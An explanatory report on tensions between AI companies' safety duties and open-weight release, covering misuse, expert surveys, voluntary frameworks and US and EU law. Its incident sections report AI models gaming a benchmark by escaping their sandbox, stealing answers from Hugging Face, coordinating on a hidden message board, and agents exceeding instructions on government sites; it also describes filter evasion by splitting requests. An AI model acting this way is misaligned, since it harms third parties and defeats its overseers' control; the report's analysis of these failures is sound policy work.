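# Corporate responsibility for AI safety and the decentralisation of AI power

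## What are the two demands, and why do they conflict?

Corporate responsibility for AI safety is the principle that companies that build artificial intelligence should keep their systems from causing serious harm, and should answer for any that occurs. The decentralisation of AI power is the aim of spreading AI beyond the few firms that lead the field, often by letting anyone download a model and run it. Many people want both, but the two conflict because a company can supervise only the systems it controls, and it loses control of a model's copies once it hands them out. If it keeps control, it also decides what everyone else may do with the technology.

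By the autumn of 2026 this had become a public dispute with a lot of money at stake. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more downloadable models, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours more caution. Anthropic sells access to models that it does not release. The same summary cited Elizabeth Seger, a governance researcher at the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises use in production through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), though its author works at the AI company Reflection and is arguing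 for open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, describes both dangers: making some models downloadable might enable acute misuse, while withholding others might concentrate a great deal of power.

### Weights, and who holds them

A trained AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers called weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines weights as the values that specify how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts these values repeatedly until the model performs well, and the paper puts the computing cost for a leading model of the time at $10 million to $100 million. The trained weights are stored in a file, which in 2023 usually took up less than 256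 gigabytes, so copying a model costs very little. Anyone who has the weights, the model's design and a little code to run them has a working model.

With a closed model, the company keeps the file on servers it controls. Users send requests to those servers through a website or app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. With an open-weight model, users download the file and run it on their own hardware or on rented computers, and they need no further contact with the developer. Some of these models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Most of the capable ones come from Chinese developers. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model it tested was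 four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through apps and APIs (some of which let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data), to releases that include the weights, the training data and the code with no restrictions on use. An "open-weight" release can therefore include less than an "open source" one. None of the sixteen notable open releases compared in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The weights matter most for the conflict between safety and decentralisation, since people need them to run and alter the model. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce against someone the developer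 cannot see. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military users allegedly adopted although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

### Four duties, and four things to spread

"Safety" in this debate covers several obligations that apply at different times. Before release, a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. While people are using the model, someone can watch for abuse, block requests and close accounts. After something goes wrong, there is a duty to report the incident to an authority, and there may be a duty to pay for the harm. Existing laws and codes cover some of these obligations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI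 covers evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents for the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. Seger and colleagues list liability law, which makes companies pay for harm, as one way governments could enforce safe release.

Decentralisation is just as much of a bundle. Seger and co-authors (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separated four things that people mean when they call for AI to be democratised:

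- Use: more people can use AI and benefit from it.
- Development: more people can help design, build and adapt it.
- Profits: the money that AI earns reaches more people.
- Governance: more people have a say in how AI is built, used, shared and regulated.

These goals can conflict, which is why the paper gives governance the leading role. If wider use brings wider misuse, someone has to decide how much of each to accept, and the case for broad public input is strongest for that decision.

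Publishing weights helps some of the four much more than others. Seger and colleagues find that it helps development most, and most directly, because outsiders can study and modify the model. Building a new model from scratch still takes money, computing power and data that few have. Publishing weights also helps use, because people can adapt a model to needs that a large company has no commercial reason to serve. Mozilla's report describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

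Publishing a model's weights has a mixed effect on how widely profits are shared. Users who download the model pay its developer nothing, and rival businesses can build on it. But the developer can use outsiders' improvements in its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Publishing weights decentralises governance the least, because the company alone makes that decision for everyone and the public gets no vote on what it trains next.

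Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) rate governance more highly. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they count decentralised governance among the benefits of open release, arguing that it gives more people influence over how AI is developed and evaluated. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, produced the framework jointly. The disagreement seems to be largely about whose influence counts. Seger and colleagues accept that researchers and developers outside the big firms gain influence, but argue that the wider public gains very little because most people can't retrain a language model.

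Profits and governance can also spread while the weights stay closed. A state can tax AI companies and redistribute the money. Citizens' assemblies or boards chosen by lot can take part in a company's decisions, and elected governments can regulate it. People can sometimes even benefit from a system's use without having access to it. In one of Seger and colleagues' examples, a designated operator runs a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons, and the medicines reach everyone who needs them.

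### One request, two routes

Suppose someone wants to break into a hospital's computer network and asks an AI model to find the weak points and write the attack code.

A request made through a company's service goes to machines that the company runs. A filter can flag it before the model answers, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to, and another filter can check the output. The company can also log the exchange, connect it with earlier requests from the same account, close the account and pass what it knows to the authorities. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including cyber operations, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. This is Anthropic's account of its own performance,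 and it can't show how much the company missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful help by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces across separate conversations. Enforcement also sometimes catches the wrong people and can hinder legitimate safety research.

If the attacker has downloaded a model, the request never leaves a machine that the attacker owns or rents. The model may still refuse at first, because the developer's refusal training is part of the weights. But the attacker can train the refusals away, or download a version from which someone else has already removed them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but the attacker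 can leave the filters off.

| | Through the company's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the request? | The user and the company | The user |
| Who can refuse it? | The company, through the model's training, filters and account bans | Nobody reliably; the user can remove the model's trained refusals |
| Who can record it? | The company, in its logs | The user, who has every reason not to |
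| Who can answer for it? | The user, whom the logs may help to identify; the company, for how it ran the service | The user, if investigators find them some other way; the developer, for its decision to release and the state of the model at that point |

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers who used the leading hosted models risked exposing their methods, goals and targets to defenders, and that this seems to have held many of them back until a capable downloadable model removed the risk. This is an inference, since attackers don't publish their reasons. There is at least some sign that attackers use open models in practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the firm Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. The largest open-weight models take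 substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from modified frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, at least until one of those groups shares its altered version.

There is also a third route, in which people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which is sometimes the developer itself. Many people use the models this way. The host, whether or not it made the model, can see, refuse and record requests just as Anthropic can with Claude. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, set limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

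### Where the demands collide

A company can meet its duty to test a model and still release the weights, because it can finish the testing first. According to Tse and colleagues, whose account Z.ai helped to write, Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its own service, and released the weights only when the safety evaluations were complete. Open release does make testing harder. An evaluator of a closed model can examine the system as the company will run it, including its filters, but an evaluator of an open model has to consider what a skilled outsider could make it do after retraining it. Toh and Jain argue that a good result for the original model is weak evidence about the safety of modified versions. If testing shows that a model is too dangerous to publish, safety and openness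 do conflict over that model.

After releasing a model, a developer can also still report flaws it finds in its own copy and attacks that victims or investigators bring to its attention. It will hear of fewer, because it has no logs of how others use the model. Liability requires even less control. A carmaker can owe damages for a faulty brake long after it has sold the car, and a legislature could treat the release of a model in much the same way. The practical obstacle is proof. Tse and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot trace a given misuse back to its source, so a hospital might never learn which developer's model its attacker used.

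Policing, by contrast, has to happen while the model is being used, and it needs someone between the user and the model. Tse and colleagues examined an earlier safety framework, written for closed models, to see which measures would still work after the weights were released. Checks on customers' identity, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy the model all failed, because each depends on the developer controlling the interface. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European code recognises that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release, and steers their developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

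The conflict is therefore narrower than either side's slogans suggest. A developer cannot police every use of a model and also let people run and rebuild it without the developer's involvement. So one of the four duties, policing use, conflicts with two of the four kinds of decentralisation, use and development, and only when these happen through downloads. A company can still police its own service while a government taxes its profits or a public body writes the rules it enforces.

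Where the two demands do conflict, better engineering may not resolve the conflict. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties that set open weights apart: broader access, more room to customise, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to withdraw it and no way to monitor it. All five follow from the user holding the file, though advocates of openness tend to quote the start of the list and safety researchers the end. A clinic that wants to keep patients' records from an American software company relies on the same property as an attacker who wants to keep a plan from the police.

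A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot undo that decision, so a cautious developer has a reason to wait. The drawback is that, in the meantime, the developer keeps deciding who may use the model and for what.

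## Why do experts hold AI developers responsible, and do developers do what they promise?

The argument for giving a company this kind of control predates AI. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should charge the cost of an accident to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider, and it need not be the party most to blame. Suppose a factory saw keeps injuring careless workers. Its manufacturer could add a guard for a few dollars, far less than it would cost to make every worker careful all day. Making the manufacturer pay for the injuries gives it a reason to add the guard.

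Deliberate misuse is harder, because the person who could most cheaply avoid the harm is the one who wants to cause it. Reinier Kraakman, another legal scholar, dealt with this kind of case in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper, for Kraakman, is a private party that can disrupt someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor does by refusing to approve false accounts. Gatekeeper liability penalises the auditor who approves them anyway. Kraakman thought it made sense under four conditions:

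- Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter enough serious misconduct.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A developer that runs its model as a service meets some of these conditions. Police may never find a hacker in another country, but the developer receives the hacker's request and can refuse it. Most of the harm would fall on strangers, so the developer may not look very hard for misuse unless someone forces it to. The main weakness is that an attacker who is refused can try a rival company or download an open-weight model. If those are nearly as good, the refusal prevents little. Detecting misuse can also be expensive, because an attacker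 and a defender may send almost identical requests.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers can reduce risks on a large scale. A single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so one improvement to the model or its filters can reduce several risks across all its users at once. The businesses and individuals who use it would often act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms.

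That argument is weaker when the danger comes from how someone sets the model up. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, think researchers have neglected the companies that build and supply AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks. These companies often didn't train the underlying model, but they decide how much an agent may do without asking and which safeguards come with it. Simons and colleagues suggest that developers get most of the attention partly because training a leading model takes so much computing power that a government has only a few firms to watch.

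### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about responsibility for AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

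The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should lead the effort against a risk), capability (whether it had the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much it contributed to the harm). On a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI scored only 2 to 3, although the panel thought they and AI users were the most vulnerable.

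One panellist compared AI developers to social media platforms: people choose to share misinformation, but the platform is the best place to intervene. Another thought governments bore even more responsibility than companies, since protecting the public ultimately falls to them. The results therefore give little support for self-regulation by developers. Saeri and colleagues note that the public also depends on manufacturers and engineers for safe aircraft and medicines, but that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability keep those industries under pressure. They found that such mechanisms are new or missing for AI.

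The panel also worried about the power of the companies it wanted to hold responsible. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a comparable scale. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

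| Risk | Average chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation here means AI concentrating power and resources among those who own or can use the strongest systems. The mitigations reduced this risk the least of the four. Saeri and colleagues say it persists because of economies of scale in computing and because commercial and political power reinforce each other. They argue that a developer's safety team cannot fix either, so the remedies have to come from areas such as competition policy and labour protection. A company could therefore meet every safety duty discussed so far without reducing this risk.

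The percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs, and nobody can check them against past frequencies because most of these events have none. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation runs from about 12% to 25%, so its exact place in the ranking is doubtful. The survey also described the mitigations in a single sentence, so the experts had to imagine the details and did not all picture the same measures.

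The way participants were recruited may have raised the estimates. The researchers invited people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, recruited through professional networks and accepted volunteers. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to complete it. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. They were not trained forecasters, and earlier forecasting research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions do.

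The responsibility ratings do not depend on forecasting skill, but they are ambiguous because each expert gave one combined score. A 5 might mean that developers ought to act, that they are able to, or that they cause the harm. Developers make the models and employ the people who understand them, so they would almost certainly score high on ability to act and on causing the harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement over responsibility is largely about values, and that more data would not settle it. They also did not ask which safety measures work.

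### Promises the companies wrote themselves

Most of developers' commitments are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from 2023, was an early model for these commitments. It suggested that companies name in advance the levels of risk that would worry them, commit to specific safeguards at each level, and be ready to pause development or release if the safeguards were missing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

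OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI itself sets these thresholds and decides when a model has crossed one. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

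A developer can also change its promises. The same 2025 revision let OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI said that it would not do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic also loosened its policy in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the company dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, reasoning that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors carried on. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its whole rulebook. Revisions can be improvements, and policies written for weaker models do go out of date, but the public can't rely much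 on a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome.

Simons and colleagues mention two outside groups that grade AI developers against criteria set by experts. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, and SaferAI rates companies' risk management. No company earned better than a C+ overall in the 2025 editions of the index. These groups rely mostly on what companies publish or agree to tell them, so they can spot a missing policy more easily than they can tell whether a company's controls work.

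### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes uploads, which let it run code on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It reported the attack to the police but did not know who was behind it.

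Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it. OpenAI (2026) is a first-hand account, though it comes from the company whose controls failed. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters it applies in its public service. The models could not reach the internet directly and could only install software packages through an intermediary program.

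The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get into other parts of OpenAI's research network, until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its production database. OpenAI says the models were fixated on solving the benchmark, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They also used four accounts on other companies' services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. Thousands of agents had coordinated through a secret message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

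OpenAI says that its security team also noticed the unusual activity. By the time the two companies spoke, however, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems and begun to investigate. Its staff had first tried to use leading closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the providers' filters had blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Still, the episode shows that Kraakman's condition about detection is hard to meet, because a gatekeeper that cannot distinguish investigators from intruders at a reasonable cost will turn away some of the people it is meant to protect.

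It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke a promise. It had rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity, and its framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated "Critical". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if this episode did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view in the article was that Critical might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a different model, Astra, had reached that level. The models that broke into Hugging Face therefore never received the rating, and no outside body was responsible for deciding whether they should have.

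OpenAI (2025) gave a broader assurance, which held up less well. In an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, the company said it was protecting the environments where it trains models by implementing strict access controls and having insiders and outsiders try to break into its systems. It may well have been doing all of this, but the controls still failed against its own models, and another company bore some of the harm.

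The intrusion also complicates the comparison between closed and open models, because OpenAI had never published these weights and it controlled the machines, the accounts and the filters. A company that keeps a model closed is able to supervise it, but still has to do so well, including when it has switched off some of its controls for a test.

Outsiders pressed for more detail. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as wanting the company to share far more so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI did let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spend six days on its premises, and they published their own analysis. METR later called for independent investigations of such incidents, with access that few companies would give easily. According to The Decoder's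 *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour.

### Two pauses

In August, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks and described a new alarm system. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to stop the training run or test. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after a monitor first detects something. The monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts does not always accurately reflect its motives.

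The new measures included tighter limits on network access, eWeek reported. A month later, on 20 September, a model escaped again. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

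The wider halt came only hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. They do not appear to have exposed anything confidential. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

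Training resumed on 1 October in offline environments. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports an 11-day suspension, counted from the incident. Condon says the decision to halt everything came about five days after that, so the full stop may have lasted less than a week.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out controls for each stage of a model's life. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and an automatic system stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. When someone orders a research job to halt, the model's output should stop within 35 seconds. That is quick, but the protection still depends on how soon a person or a monitor detects the problem.

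These controls directly address the failures of the summer and autumn, and OpenAI has started to let others examine its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, describes a pilot in which METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire assess its models and monitoring on site, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The arrangement remains voluntary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also makes clear that the work is unfinished. The company wants written safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, but matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is still a goal.

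OpenAI's record is therefore mixed. It disclosed its part in the intrusion, accepted outside investigators and stopped work that it could have continued. But the safeguards it had promised failed, the first round of repairs left a hole, and the company itself decided when it was safe to start again. Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI because it had the best-known failure and published a lot about it. A company that has published less may have done better, or may have reported less of what went wrong.

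### Why competition weakens a voluntary duty

An AI developer pays for its own caution, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Saeri and colleagues call this a collective-action problem. To take invented figures, suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost its developer $200 million and prevent an average of $1 billion in harm. The delay would leave society $800 million better off. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the delay would save it $100 million, so a company that cares only about its profits would release the model without waiting.

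In general, such a company waits only if *s* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *H* is the expected harm that waiting would prevent, *s* is the share of that harm the company would bear, and *C* is what it would lose by waiting. Competition raises *C* because customers, staff and investors can move to a rival while the company waits. Liability and compulsory insurance raise *s*. An agreement among rivals to wait together would lower *C*, but it brings other difficulties.

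The companies' conduct fits this account fairly well. OpenAI's 2025 clause allowed it to revisit its standards if a rival's were lower, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, citing a 186-page risk report it had written itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that both companies were heading for stock market listings. If OpenAI's monitoring does use 20% more computing power, a competitor without it can train more for the same money.

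The two pauses are evidence on the other side, since they show that a company will sometimes accept the losses from stopping. But neither was purely voluntary in spirit. Both followed embarrassing failures, and Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts at the time of the second. Both were also so short that a rival could gain only a few weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for six months because of a danger that only its own staff had seen.

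OpenAI now makes much the same argument about itself. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said in November that a lab can lose ground if it holds back alone, and proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked. A month earlier, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face intrusion and asked governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control.

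Companies that ask for rules may also want to shape them. Saeri and colleagues warn that the competition that discourages precaution also gives developers a reason to press for weaker regulation or offer self-regulation instead. If developers succeed, they and governments, the two groups the panel held most responsible, could both fail to meet their responsibilities.

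## What safety duties does the law place on AI companies, and who is exempt?

California was the first American state to turn AI developers' safety promises into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers still write their own safety frameworks and choose their own danger levels, but they must now publish the frameworks and follow them. The state's attorney general can sue those that don't.

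The law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they test for catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights from theft and decide whether to use a model internally. They can change a framework at any time, provided they publish the new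 version and their reasons within 30 days. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack on one hospital would rarely reach that level. The law is mostly about testing and reporting. It does not require a company to check who its customers are or close abusive accounts, unless the company has promised to do so in its own framework. It also gives victims no new right to compensation.

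### New York and Illinois go a little further

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same scheme. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both give developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also keep their ownership filings with state agencies up to date.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general will enforce it, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that removed the ban. New York, like California, therefore sets no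 level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that outside auditors check whether large developers follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls it the country's strictest AI safety bill to date, but not a heavy burden, since it covers only the very largest developers and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker promised to sign it. Under the state's constitution, it would become law even without his signature unless he vetoed it within 60 days of receiving it.

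California does not exempt open-weight models. Under the state's law, letting others use, modify or copy a model counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes a model's weights must produce the same report as one that launches a paid service. The other two states use largely the same definitions.

What companies must report depends on how the law defines an incident. California counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody. OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion only if it fell under a separate heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the intrusion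 met those conditions.

| Law | Computing threshold | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Passed in May 2026; the governor promised to sign |
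| EU AI Act, strictest tier | 10²⁵ | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |

### Europe's open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It divides general-purpose models into two groups. Since August 2025, the developer of any such model on the EU market has had to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
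- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

The Act presumes that a model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Following the EU's code of practice is one way to show compliance. The Act goes further than California's law because it requires a company to reduce the risks as well as describe how it handles them.

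The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these duties, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. For a company with €40 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% would be €1.2 billion. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The exemption for open-source models is fairly small. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines rule out models that the developer charges for, and licences that forbid commercial use or require companies with many users to ask permission. A developer that qualifies can skip the first two duties in the list above, and if it is based outside the EU, it does not need to appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that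 anyone can already examine an open model. But the weights do not reveal whose work the developer trained the model on, so the copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory.

The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. Publishing the weights makes a model easier to study but no less useful to someone building a weapon. The Act's preamble also gives a practical reason for involving regulators early, which is that compliance measures may be harder to carry out once the weights are public. For example, the Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but that would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

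### Who pays the victims in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides for compensation, which fines do not. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm caused by defects, including injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, even if they were not careless. Only individuals can claim, so after an attack on a hospital, an injured patient might recover money but the hospital could not.

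The directive leaves out free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a model and a company builds it into a product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for a defect in the model. Open weights alone do not qualify a model for the exclusion. A firm that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service may well be acting commercially, though courts have not yet decided such a case.

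A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from something still under its control, such as a software update. A company that runs its model on its own servers and updates it every few weeks could therefore be liable for defects introduced by those updates, while the publisher of a downloaded model would not be liable for changes other people make.

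### What Congress has considered

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The main dispute is over what states should give up in exchange for a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later proposals would override fewer state laws and offer more safety rules in return.

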